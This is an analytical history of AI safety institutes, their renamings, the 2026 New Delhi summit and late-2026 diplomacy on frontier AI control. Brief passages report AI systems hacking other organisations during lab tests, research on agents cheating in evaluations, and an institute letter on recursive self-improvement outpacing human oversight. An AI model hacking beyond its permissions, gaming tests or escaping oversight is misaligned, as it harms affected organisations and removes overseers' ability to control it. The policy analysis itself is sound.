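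AI Now, an American research institute critical of the large technology companies, was worried about the British institute's new partnerships. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), saw the defence partnership as a sign that Britain was moving towards using frontier AI in its armed forces. She argued that these models have security flaws that are hard to patch, and that adversaries could extract sensitive data used in their training. She warned that superficial tests might give such systems "a clean chit before they are ready", and wanted evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry.

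Her first point goes beyond Kyle's announcement, which described an assessment of what frontier models can do in sensitive science and included no plan to buy them for the army. Her point about independence is stronger. The press release announcing the institute's new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, and it quoted the company's chief executive promising to keep working with the institute. A separate government unit had made the deal, but the same department now wanted both Anthropic's help and an honest test of its models, and the institute still needed the company's consent to access them.

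The government replied that businesses will use AI only if they trust it, so testing helps growth. Kyle promised that the tests were "not a barrier to market access". This is true because the institute can't block a release, but that also means a company could ignore a bad result.

### The American institute loses "safety"

The Trump administration nearly kept the word "safety" in the American institute's name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on 29 May that officials were about to adopt that name, and that a draft press release gave the body largely the same responsibilities. Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

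Howard Lutnick complained in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". It's hard to see how his criticism applied to the old institute, which could not regulate anyone and relied on voluntary agreements.

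The new mandate is more sober than the rest of the statement announcing it. CAISI is to help industry write voluntary standards, make agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks. It should concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It must also evaluate the AI of America's adversaries, check it for hidden back doors, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

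| Subject | Britain, November 2023 | Britain, February 2025 | United States, November 2023 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse for weapons and cyber-attacks | One of four test areas | The main focus, with crime added | Tests for dangerous capabilities | The main focus of tests |
| Loss of control | One of four test areas | Kept | Not named in the founding announcement | Not named |
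| Bias and discrimination | Part of one test area | Moved to other programmes | Included | Not named |
| Foreign models | No separate task | Test models from any country | No separate task | Assess "adversary" systems |
| Work abroad | Share findings with other countries | Share results with allies | Coordinate with similar institutes | Oppose foreign regulation |

An official who interpreted the word "demonstrable" in the mandate strictly could put off work on loss of control until something had gone wrong. A laboratory can show that a model finds flaws in software, but it's much harder to show in advance that a future model would evade human oversight.

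American commentators disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group, saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a body that would stress AI's commercial potential while still checking systems for safety and vulnerabilities. MacKenzie is right that the testing survived, but Carvao better explains its purpose, since the same body must now help American companies against foreign rules.

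### Testing returns, and so does a new name

In May 2026, the centre agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, as ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) reported. Such evaluations were the core of what governments had wanted at Bletchley, but the Trump administration had mostly left AI companies alone until then. ABC Color and Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026) both linked the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding flaws in software that the company had withheld it from the public. ABC Color also reported that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had left in March, and that the White House chief of staff and the Treasury Secretary had taken a leading role in AI policy.

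The centre's director, Chris Fall, said that "independent and rigorous" measurement was essential to understanding frontier AI and what it meant for national security. The old institute's founders could have said the same. The declarations had failed to protect such measurement, and it seems to have returned only because of one alarming model.

The word "safety" did not come back with it. NIST also dropped the word from the name of the institute's consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations that advise on measurement. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found it unclear what the group had done since 2024, because NIST had published no records of its meetings or results. One of the consortium's six new task groups is to study bias in generative AI, a subject missing from the centre's mandate.

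The next renaming, which had little to do with testing, came on 29 September 2026, when Trump ordered the federal government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), on the conservative news site RedState, reprints the order's reasoning that today's systems represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". The order uses the term as praise for products already on sale, whereas researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people at almost everything, and many of them use it in warnings.

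Agencies complied quickly. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by the day after the order. Dinner (2026), in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, used internal documents and recordings to show senior NASA officials pressing staff to change the agency's communications and digital systems.

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name the Associated Press used on 30 November. Its duties barely changed. The list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* matches Lutnick's almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The page also features an assessment of a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and research on cheating in tests of AI agents. Such cheating is close to the deception that worried people at Bletchley, though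 the mandate doesn't mention loss of control.

A bill before the House Science Committee would rename the American body the "Center for AI Security and Innovation" and establish it in law. The new name would be closer to the British institute's, and the legal basis would make the center harder for a later Commerce Secretary to abolish.

### The difference in money

The Associated Press puts the American budget at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British. But Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, the British £66 million is about $89 million, and the American budget is closer to one-ninth of it.

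The gap will probably widen. The October 2026 Budget added £120 million for the British institute, though press reports did not say over how many years. If ministers spread it evenly over three years, the institute would have about £106 million a year, or 14 times the American figure. Araujo and colleagues already gave the American budget as $10 million in 2024, so neither renaming seems to have changed the American centre's funding.

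This division of labour is odd because the Bletchley agreement on testing had left most of the work to the United States. The United States has most of the leading developers, but it now spends far less on its testing body than Britain, which hosts one large laboratory. The comparison understates American capacity, because CAISI does only unclassified evaluations and can call on the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. Expansión reported, for example, that the National Security Agency was testing Mythos. But those agencies have their own secrets to keep, and less reason than NIST to publish a method that other countries could use.

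British spending also shows what the focus on "security" leads to. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), ministers argue that Britain will get the economic benefits of AI only if it can withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), from an industry association that had lobbied for more money for the institute, counts at least £415 million for AI security in the autumn package. Of this, £120 million is for the institute, and most of the rest is for biosecurity and cyber defence. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists a further £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue. By 2026 Britain was paying for people to respond to incidents of loss of control, which had been a subject for research in 2023.

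### The network after Seoul

In Seoul, leaders declared an ambition to link their testing institutes but gave the network no budget or date. The United States convened the network's first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, about two weeks after Trump won the presidential election.

The month before, Araujo and colleagues had counted seven jurisdictions with a comparable institution, and the institutions differed a great deal. The EU's AI Office regulates the Union's AI market as well as evaluating models. Singapore had given new work to an existing research centre, and Canada had published little about its plans. The network's founding members in San Francisco were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy had backed the Seoul text but had no seats of their own. Kenya had not been part of the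 leaders' agreement in Seoul, so the network was slightly less limited to rich allies than the group that had planned it.

Its most useful work has been joint testing. If two institutes test the same model and get different results, a company can cite the more favorable one, so the institutes need to find out whether the model or the method caused the difference. Members started with a model from Meta, and later tested models in several languages and tried out methods for testing AI agents. Joint testing does not require governments to agree on how much risk is acceptable, which is probably why it continued when the work on shared thresholds did not.

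American commitment to the network looked doubtful for a while. Axios reported that the US institute had been left out of the Paris summit, less than three months after the US government had hosted the network. In December 2025, members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes a narrower purpose and contains neither "safety" nor "security", which suits both the British institute, whose name includes "security", and the American centre, whose name includes neither word. In 2023 the American institute had promised to "align and coordinate" its work with its counterparts abroad, whereas the centre's 2025 mandate mentions no foreign partner and directs it to secure American "dominance" of international AI standards.

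## The New Delhi summit of 2026 and the turn to access and development

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, but a year later they endorsed the declaration from the next summit, in New Delhi. The declaration required very little of them and didn't mention frontier AI. India focused its summit instead on how countries that don't build the most capable models can afford AI, adapt it to their own languages and use it in public services.

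### What India wanted

India was the first host from the Global South, a loose term for the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. According to Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organisers, described three aims shortly before the summit. Governments would discuss how to use AI to empower people and promote innovation. India would present itself as a provider of AI services to the whole world. The summit would promote wider access to computing power, data and algorithms, especially for poorer countries. The second aim was commercial, and France's aims for the Paris summit had been partly commercial too.

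India's domestic policies show what it meant by access. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips called GPUs, which few universities or small firms can afford, so the Indian government runs a subsidised national computing facility. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government paper issued the day before the summit opened, reports that the facility has more than 38,000 GPUs. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, reports a target of 100,000 by the end of 2026. The government also supports 500 doctoral students and 13,000 other students in AI, and shares more than 9,500 datasets.

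Language matters because a patient who speaks only Tamil can't use a health service's chatbot that works only in English. At the summit, the Bengaluru company Sarvam AI launched a large model that supports 22 Indian languages, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026). Singh and colleagues cite Adalat AI, a tool already used in Indian courtrooms, as an example in public services. It needs only modest resources and suits legal systems based on English common law, so some African courts are now trying it.

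The Indian government's paper includes the principle "Innovation over Restraint", which puts responsible innovation ahead of caution when other things are equal. But the paper also lists loss of control among the risks of AI and reports a recommendation to require human oversight in sensitive and critical sectors. Indian officials therefore took loss of control, one of Bletchley's main concerns, seriously at home, but left it out of the declaration they asked other governments to endorse.

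Abhishek Singh said that the safety of frontier models remained "on the table", but that "the worst has not come true" since Bletchley. He was right that the worst had not happened, but that is weak evidence about later models, which were Bletchley's main concern. Transformer noted that a week earlier Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their newest systems.

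### One theme in seven

The organisers grouped the programme under three "sutras", or guiding ideas: people, planet and progress. Seven "chakras", or themes, sat below these, each with an international working group. Six covered skills, social inclusion, science, energy-efficient AI, access to AI resources, and economic growth. Brazil and Japan chaired the seventh, "Safe and Trusted AI".

That group planned to produce a shared collection of tools for testing models and reducing bias, which became the Trusted AI Commons. It also planned a "global governance framework for AI", which the declaration does not mention. The Commons comes with a voluntary guidance note, which may be all that remains of the framework.

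By the time governments endorsed the declaration, the theme's title had changed from "Safe and Trusted AI" to "Secure and Trusted AI". Singh and colleagues argue that India had broadened the focus on safety to include AI's security implications. This is hard to accept, because governments at Bletchley had already named cybersecurity and biotechnology as their greatest concerns, and neither appears in the New Delhi declaration.

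### What the declaration contains

The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) has a short section on each theme, in which governments acknowledge a need and then point to one or more voluntary initiatives.

| Theme | What governments recognise | Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Countries need affordable connectivity and computing before they can benefit from AI | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
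| Economic growth and social good | Open-source and other accessible AI can help successful uses to spread | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of such uses |
| Secure and trusted AI | Security, voluntary industry measures and suitable policies are important | Trusted AI Commons, with tools, benchmarks and guidance |
| Science | Better access to infrastructure would help researchers use AI | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
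| Access for social empowerment | AI can give people better access to information, services and opportunities | A platform for sharing experience |
| Human capital | Workers, students and public officials need AI skills | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | AI uses growing amounts of energy and natural resources | Guiding principles on efficiency and an infrastructure playbook |

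Governments "take note of" most of these initiatives, a phrase diplomats use to acknowledge something without promising to join it. Only 25 countries and organisations endorsed the separate Charter, though it dealt with access, the summit's central subject. The declaration gives poor countries no right to chips, just as the Bletchley summit gave them no right to safety tests. It also attaches no money to any theme. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a $3 billion global fund for AI in his opening remarks, but the declaration does not mention one.

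The Impact Commons may prove the most useful of the seven initiatives. Its entries record what an AI tool achieved and what money, staff and technology another country would need to copy it. Singh and colleagues, whose institution helped build the Commons, warn that it will become unreliable without steady funding and regular updates. They also want it to include failures, which would make it much more useful to an official deciding what to buy.

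The section on secure and trusted AI has only three sentences. Governments note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", but they don't name any threats. They also recognise the importance of "security in AI systems", which normally means protecting a system from attackers. In New Delhi, governments referred only to "industry-led voluntary measures", whereas at Bletchley they had told developers of unusually powerful systems that they had a particularly strong responsibility for safety.

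Officials had settled this wording before the leaders met on 19 February. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that its secretariat sent to member states on 10 February, has a section on secure and trusted AI identical to the one in the final declaration. The later changes elsewhere corrected spelling and grammar and removed a blank space for the number of countries. An earlier version may have contained more about risk, since this draft was already a revision.

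*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that observers had expected the declaration on Friday 20 February, but it appeared late on Saturday. The organisers may have spent the extra day collecting endorsements. Nolan also says the declaration calls for ethical safeguards and transparency, but the declaration's text mentions neither.

### Why so many governments could endorse it

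When India published the text on 21 February, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it (The National, 2026). The total later reached 92.

Every member of the G7 endorsed the declaration, as did China and Russia. Sharma (2026), in *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines*, noted that Israel and Iran both signed on, as did Russia and Ukraine. He thought it a great sign that rivals could agree, but he also found the seven themes "broad and generic", which he thought agreement among so many governments usually requires.

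The European Union and the United States could both endorse the summit's Leaders' Declaration because it doesn't contain the word "governance". The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presented the EU's endorsement as part of its commitment to "strengthening global AI governance". The head of the American delegation told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

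### What the United States gained

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, led the American delegation. His speech, published as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), does not mention the declaration, so readers have to infer his government's reasons for endorsing it.

The text leaves out most of what American officials reportedly disliked in Paris. It doesn't use the words "inclusive" or "diversity", and it treats energy as a question of efficiency. Governments also promise to respect national sovereignty and describe nearly every initiative as voluntary. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), written by researchers who took part in the summit, suggests that the US endorsement may show some openness to voluntary cooperation. That is possible, but the endorsement is weak evidence of it because the text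 requires no change of policy.

The New Delhi summit's focus on access to AI also suited the United States much better than Bletchley's focus on dangerous frontier models. American companies could sell access to AI, whereas the obvious remedies for dangerous models would have placed limits on those companies.

Kratsios offered other countries the "American AI stack", meaning everything from chips and data centres to the models that run on them. He argued that no country could realistically build all of this alone, and that "real AI sovereignty" meant owning and using the best technology available. A country could keep its sensitive data at home and adapt American models to its own languages. He named two extra obstacles for developing countries, a shortage of money and a shortage of technical skill, and announced help with both. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and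 Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists the main measures:

- a new fund at the World Bank and export finance from several American agencies
- a Tech Prosperity Corps, run by the Peace Corps, to send volunteers who would help to set up AI in public services
- a scheme to include other countries' leading AI companies in American export packages
- work on standards for AI agents by the American testing centre, CAISI

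Kratsios promised that American companies would build the infrastructure, and said "it's yours". But a government that owns a data centre still needs replacement chips and new models, and a later American president might restrict their export. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral, told the summit that every organisation using AI needed access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". His company sells an alternative to American models, so he had an interest in making that argument. But Nolan also quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who said that Americans didn't seem to understand how much Trump's pursuit of Greenland had changed European views of dependence.

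India accepted part of the American offer on 20 February by joining Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip and mineral supplies. The Asia Group interprets this as hedging, since India has made separate mineral deals with Argentina, Chile and Zambia.

Kratsios also repeated Vance's argument that safety rules protect established companies, and added that a focus on "speculative risks" keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. Costly rules could have that effect, but his example of exclusion was a Biden-era export rule that had put India in a lower tier of buyers. The US had adopted that rule without any request from the summits.

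### What had changed for Britain

Britain's decision is harder to explain. At the Paris summit, Britain had wanted a better balance between opportunity and security, and of the two, the New Delhi declaration clearly covers opportunity. Deputy Prime Minister David Lammy led the British delegation, and NDTV (2026) reported that he would explore how British and Indian innovations were changing health, education and local government.

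But Britain had found the Paris text inadequate on global governance and national security, and the New Delhi text was even weaker on both. It does not address governance and contains one vague sentence about "potential security aspects". British ministers do not seem to have explained publicly why this was now acceptable.

The clearest difference from Paris is that the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Refusing would have left Britain as the only G7 country outside the agreement, while endorsing it had no downside. This makes the British government's earlier claim that its refusal in Paris "isn't about the US" somewhat harder to believe, though it does not prove that Britain was following the United States.

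### What the companies promised

On 19 February, 13 AI companies and research groups made the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, along with Sarvam AI and other Indian developers. These commitments have little in common with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul, despite the similar name.

In the first promise, companies agree to study how people use their systems and to publish the results as combined, anonymised data by the next summit. Officials hope to learn which jobs and skills AI is changing. If the data showed that accountants were handing routine bookkeeping to AI, for example, a labour ministry could revise its training courses. Abhishek Singh had pushed for this promise before the summit, citing the data that Anthropic already published.

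The second promise is to improve the testing of models in different languages and cultures. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call this a "massive step forward" in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* and explain why it will be difficult. Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one existing test. A test translated from English may also include the wrong questions. Tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in most Western countries, so a health test written for Americans may hardly cover it.

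In Seoul, companies promised to hold back a model if they could not make it safe enough. The New Delhi commitments require them only to measure and publish. A company that finds its model gives bad medical advice in Swahili has kept its promise by running the test, and it can keep selling the model in Kenya.

The two sets of promises also differ in whether they conflict with a company's commercial interests. Withholding a finished model costs a company revenue, which helps explain why several companies later weakened their promises to stop. But a company that wants Indian customers already has a reason to make its model work in Hindi. Anthropic announced during the summit that India had become its second-largest market and that it was opening an office in Bengaluru.

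The New Delhi promises are easier to check in one respect, because outsiders can see whether a company has published its usage data by the deadline. Companies are to report progress through established channels, such as a disclosure scheme the OECD runs for the G7. The testing promise is looser because it allows "flexibility" in tools and methods, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). One company could test dozens of languages thoroughly while another tested a few lightly. Bhatia and colleagues want independent researchers to do some of the testing and object to letting companies choose their own evaluators.

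Better testing across languages could also help reduce misuse. A safeguard that detects a request for help with a weapon in English may miss the same request in Telugu. The commitments do not prioritise testing safeguards this way, but a company could do it alongside its other language tests.

Computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that having any commitments at all was a good sign, and that he hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute was less satisfied. He said that people had discussed loss of control and national security risks in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome did not include them.

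### Growth in place of safety

Anda Bologa, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, wrote for the center that the world of Bletchley had "vanished" and that governments now treated AI mainly as an economic asset to win. She argued that the New Delhi declaration attracted so many endorsers because it set a low bar, with no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. The text did lack such expectations, but the Bletchley Declaration had not created enforceable duties either, and the testing institutes that followed it were still at work.

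The investment announcements support her view that growth had taken over. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's electronics minister, expected more than $200 billion in AI and related investment within two years. But the two largest pledges, $110 billion from Reliance over seven years and $100 billion from Adani by 2035, would bring only about $50 billion in the first two years if spent at an even pace. Microsoft also counted $50 billion for the Global South that it had already promised.

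Brookings researchers called the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference" but thought safety was still on the agenda, citing sessions on testing models and Yoshua Bengio's presentation of the second International AI Safety Report. They saw it treated as a practical problem of tests and standards, which is a smaller role than it had at Bletchley.

Transformer had predicted that the summit would achieve little because it tried to cover almost every important question about AI. Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded the discussion group AI Safety Connect, worried that seven themes would dilute what Bletchley had started. Lucia Velasco questioned why an AI superpower would discuss a national security problem with a country that had little role in building advanced AI. She and her co-authors had proposed a small group for the safety of advanced AI and a larger one for its public benefits.

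The prediction on frontier risk proved largely correct. On access, the summit did better than Transformer expected, producing two company promises and several shared projects. A separate small group would make detailed safety talks easier but would exclude most countries, as the second day at Bletchley did.

### Who had a voice

The Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* (2026) welcomed an "expanded and diversified" circle of participants. This was partly praise for the organisation's own work, because it had brought nearly 50 academics and civil society leaders from developing countries to New Delhi. Brookings also stressed the importance of a host from the Global South, and saw the focus on spreading AI as a response to many countries' fear that costs, regulations or unsuitable products would exclude them.

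Participation was wider, but not everyone had an equal say. techUK's *Key Outcomes from the 2026 AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported critics' complaints that the leaders' plenary and a round table for chief executives put companies on a par with governments, while trade unions and human rights groups had no comparable platform. China endorsed the declaration but was largely absent from the summit, partly because of the Chinese New Year.

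Some of the new participants wanted to work on AI safety too. Rachel Adams, founder of the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, had complained that mainstream safety discussions didn't include enough expertise from the Global South. At the summit, 15 research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere launched a network for safety research suited to developing countries.

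## The return of frontier risk in late 2026

The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 did not mention frontier AI. By the autumn, presidents and prime ministers were again calling for human control of the most capable systems, but mostly outside the AI summit series, at the UN, in talks between Washington and Beijing, and at a meeting Emmanuel Macron called in Paris. On 30 November, Andy Burnham, Britain's Prime Minister since July, proposed that the G20 group of large economies agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when it meets in Britain in November 2027.

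Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI systems had hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

### A lunch in Évian and a dialogue at the UN

The G7 leaders had taken up the subject in June, with little result. At their summit in Évian, they had a working lunch with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to SecurityWeek, the theme was the "safe, rapid and effective deployment" of AI, which gave speed as much weight as safety. A few days earlier, Anthropic had taken its two newest models offline to comply with a US government directive, although it thought the government's security concern did not justify the order. The dispute made Europeans more uneasy about depending on American AI.

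The leaders did not agree on a joint declaration. According to Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards*, Macron said several democracies would instead start building a platform for common AI standards, including in cybersecurity.

In July the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It cannot make rules, but it is open to every member state, unlike the G7 and the OECD, to which Britain had referred everyday harms in 2023. The UN has also set up a scientific panel on AI. El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that in September Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the panel's first thematic brief and invited experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to contribute to the panel's work.

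### The call by Norway and Finland

On 21 September, during the UN General Assembly's high-level week, the leaders of Norway and Finland published a one-page text with Britain's old term, "frontier AI", in its title. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Another country may have joined by then, or Stanciuc may have counted Finland twice, since both its president and prime minister signed.

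The leaders wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", and they made three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
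- UN members should explore creating an international institution to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross "capability thresholds".

The first request goes well beyond Bletchley, where governments called for testing but not for making it compulsory. Its wording is also odd, because testing becomes mandatory when a government requires it, but the leaders addressed this point to companies and did not promise any laws. The third request depends on the kind of thresholds that governments planned at Seoul but never agreed on. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the new text doesn't define any thresholds either, bind its signatories or establish the institution.

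Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency. He said that he and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, had acted because people at AI companies were worried about their own systems (Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026)). The comparison is helpful up to a point, but an AI inspector would have to judge what a model can do, which is much harder than measuring a stock of uranium and checking it against a country's records, as nuclear inspectors can. The testing institutes are still working out how to get consistent results from the same model.

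Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, who had also criticised the Paris summit, thought the leaders had misunderstood the problem. He believed society is losing control of the companies that make AI, not of the technology. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports his argument that a global agreement would take years while the companies carried on. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. He is probably right about the delay, since the nuclear agency that President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 began work only in 1957. But prosecution usually comes after the damage, so governments could also have models examined before release, as the leaders wanted.

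The signatories differed considerably from the group that had met at Bletchley. Half of the 20 countries had not been there, including Norway and Finland themselves. None of the four governments that had hosted an AI summit signed, and neither did Switzerland, the next host. China and the United States did not sign either.

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) called Britain "noticeably absent". The London think tank argued that all the signatories were middle powers, meaning countries with some influence but far less than the United States or China, and that Britain should be coordinating them. Britain does not seem to have explained its absence, though it was interested in the subject. In his own speech to the General Assembly, Burnham promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency and seek a single global set of principles and standards.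 He also announced a partnership with the United States to defend critical infrastructure using AI, according to Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*. He may have preferred to focus on a process that Britain would run and that Washington had not yet rejected, but this is a guess.

### What Washington and Beijing did

The United States and China, the two strongest AI powers, were holding talks in the same weeks. Senior officials met on 20 September and promised further talks on AI safety. After President Trump met President Xi, Axios reported that the two governments would set up a channel for AI incidents and what the Americans called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China called it an AI dialogue in its statement.

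A channel like this is useful even between rivals. If an AI agent from a Chinese company broke into an American power grid, American officials would need to find out quickly whether China had ordered an attack or the company had lost control of its agent. Britain could not have arranged such a channel in 2023, when it left China out of the agreement on testing.

On 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI, the Associated Press reported. Six days later, Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It resembles the White House commitments of July 2023 but adds an auditor.

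### France comes back to the subject

Frontier safety was a minor subject at France's 2025 summit. On 9 November 2026, Macron gathered about 50 people in Paris and by video to discuss the risks of the most advanced models. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain took part, as did the US Treasury Secretary. The meeting ended with a "Paris call" on AI safety. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the call.

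The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, building on the international network of testing institutes. Evaluators would pay special attention to cyber-attacks, to nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and to loss of control. Non-sensitive results would go into a public repository in a standard format, so that outsiders could compare different companies' models. Governments would open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable when AI causes large-scale harm, including across borders. Developers would publish what they know about their models' abilities and risks, build in ways to shut the models down, and let qualified outsiders test them.

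This covers both of Bletchley's central dangers, and it is far more specific about testing than the Bletchley Declaration. But it is weaker on stopping than the companies' Seoul promise to hold back a model they could not make safe enough. A shutdown mechanism is useful once a model is running, but a company can install one and still release a model it should have held back. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French presidency's announcement includes no timetable or penalties.

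Macron wrote afterwards that he had secured commitments "from everyone", in a post reproduced in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* names six governments that signed (Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and counts ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, had said after the meeting that countries might supervise models in different ways.

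Britain isn't among the six that BetaKit lists either, although Burnham joined the meeting remotely, offered the AI Security Institute's help and repeated his plans for the G20. Britain had therefore stayed out of two international texts within two months, both on the danger it had been the first to bring to a summit.

It did keep working with the countries behind them. On 12 November, ministers from Britain and Norway agreed to explore closer cooperation between their AI bodies on testing, and to make international rules on advanced AI more compatible. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* also commits them to look for ways their initiatives could reinforce each other. Norway will chair Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027. Its digitalisation minister has made frontier AI safety the main priority for that year,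 according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

### The UK institute's letter

Burnham made his proposal on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister. He based it on a letter from the AI Security Institute, which he asked the institute to publish that afternoon.

The letter is mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people taking part. Today a company's engineers might use a model to write some of the code for training its successor, then check it. If the successor is better at this, the engineers can give it more of the work, such as choosing which experiments to run. After several rounds, the model may be doing nearly all the research, and people may no longer understand the changes well enough to notice a mistake. If one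 version has picked up an unwanted aim, that version could pass it on to the next.

The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a Reuters report, quotes the institute's view that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. The institute did not write that it had happened. Its main conclusion, which begins "we believe, though remain highly uncertain", is that, on the current course, AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, with potentially significant harm. It was more definite about present safety techniques, writing that they have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be good enough for much more capable systems.

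ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports some of the institute's figures. The length of cyber tasks that AI could complete unaided had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026, the institute's estimate of the doubling time had fallen to less than five months, and the strongest models since then had improved faster still. Shortening the doubling time from eight months to five raises growth over a year from almost threefold to more than fivefold.

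These figures are good evidence that AI is getting better at hacking, and at an increasing rate. They are weaker evidence about self-improvement, because finding a software flaw is a problem with a clear answer, whereas much of AI research consists of deciding which questions are worth asking. The institute's uncertainty seems appropriate, since a model could become excellent at finding flaws and remain mediocre at choosing research questions.

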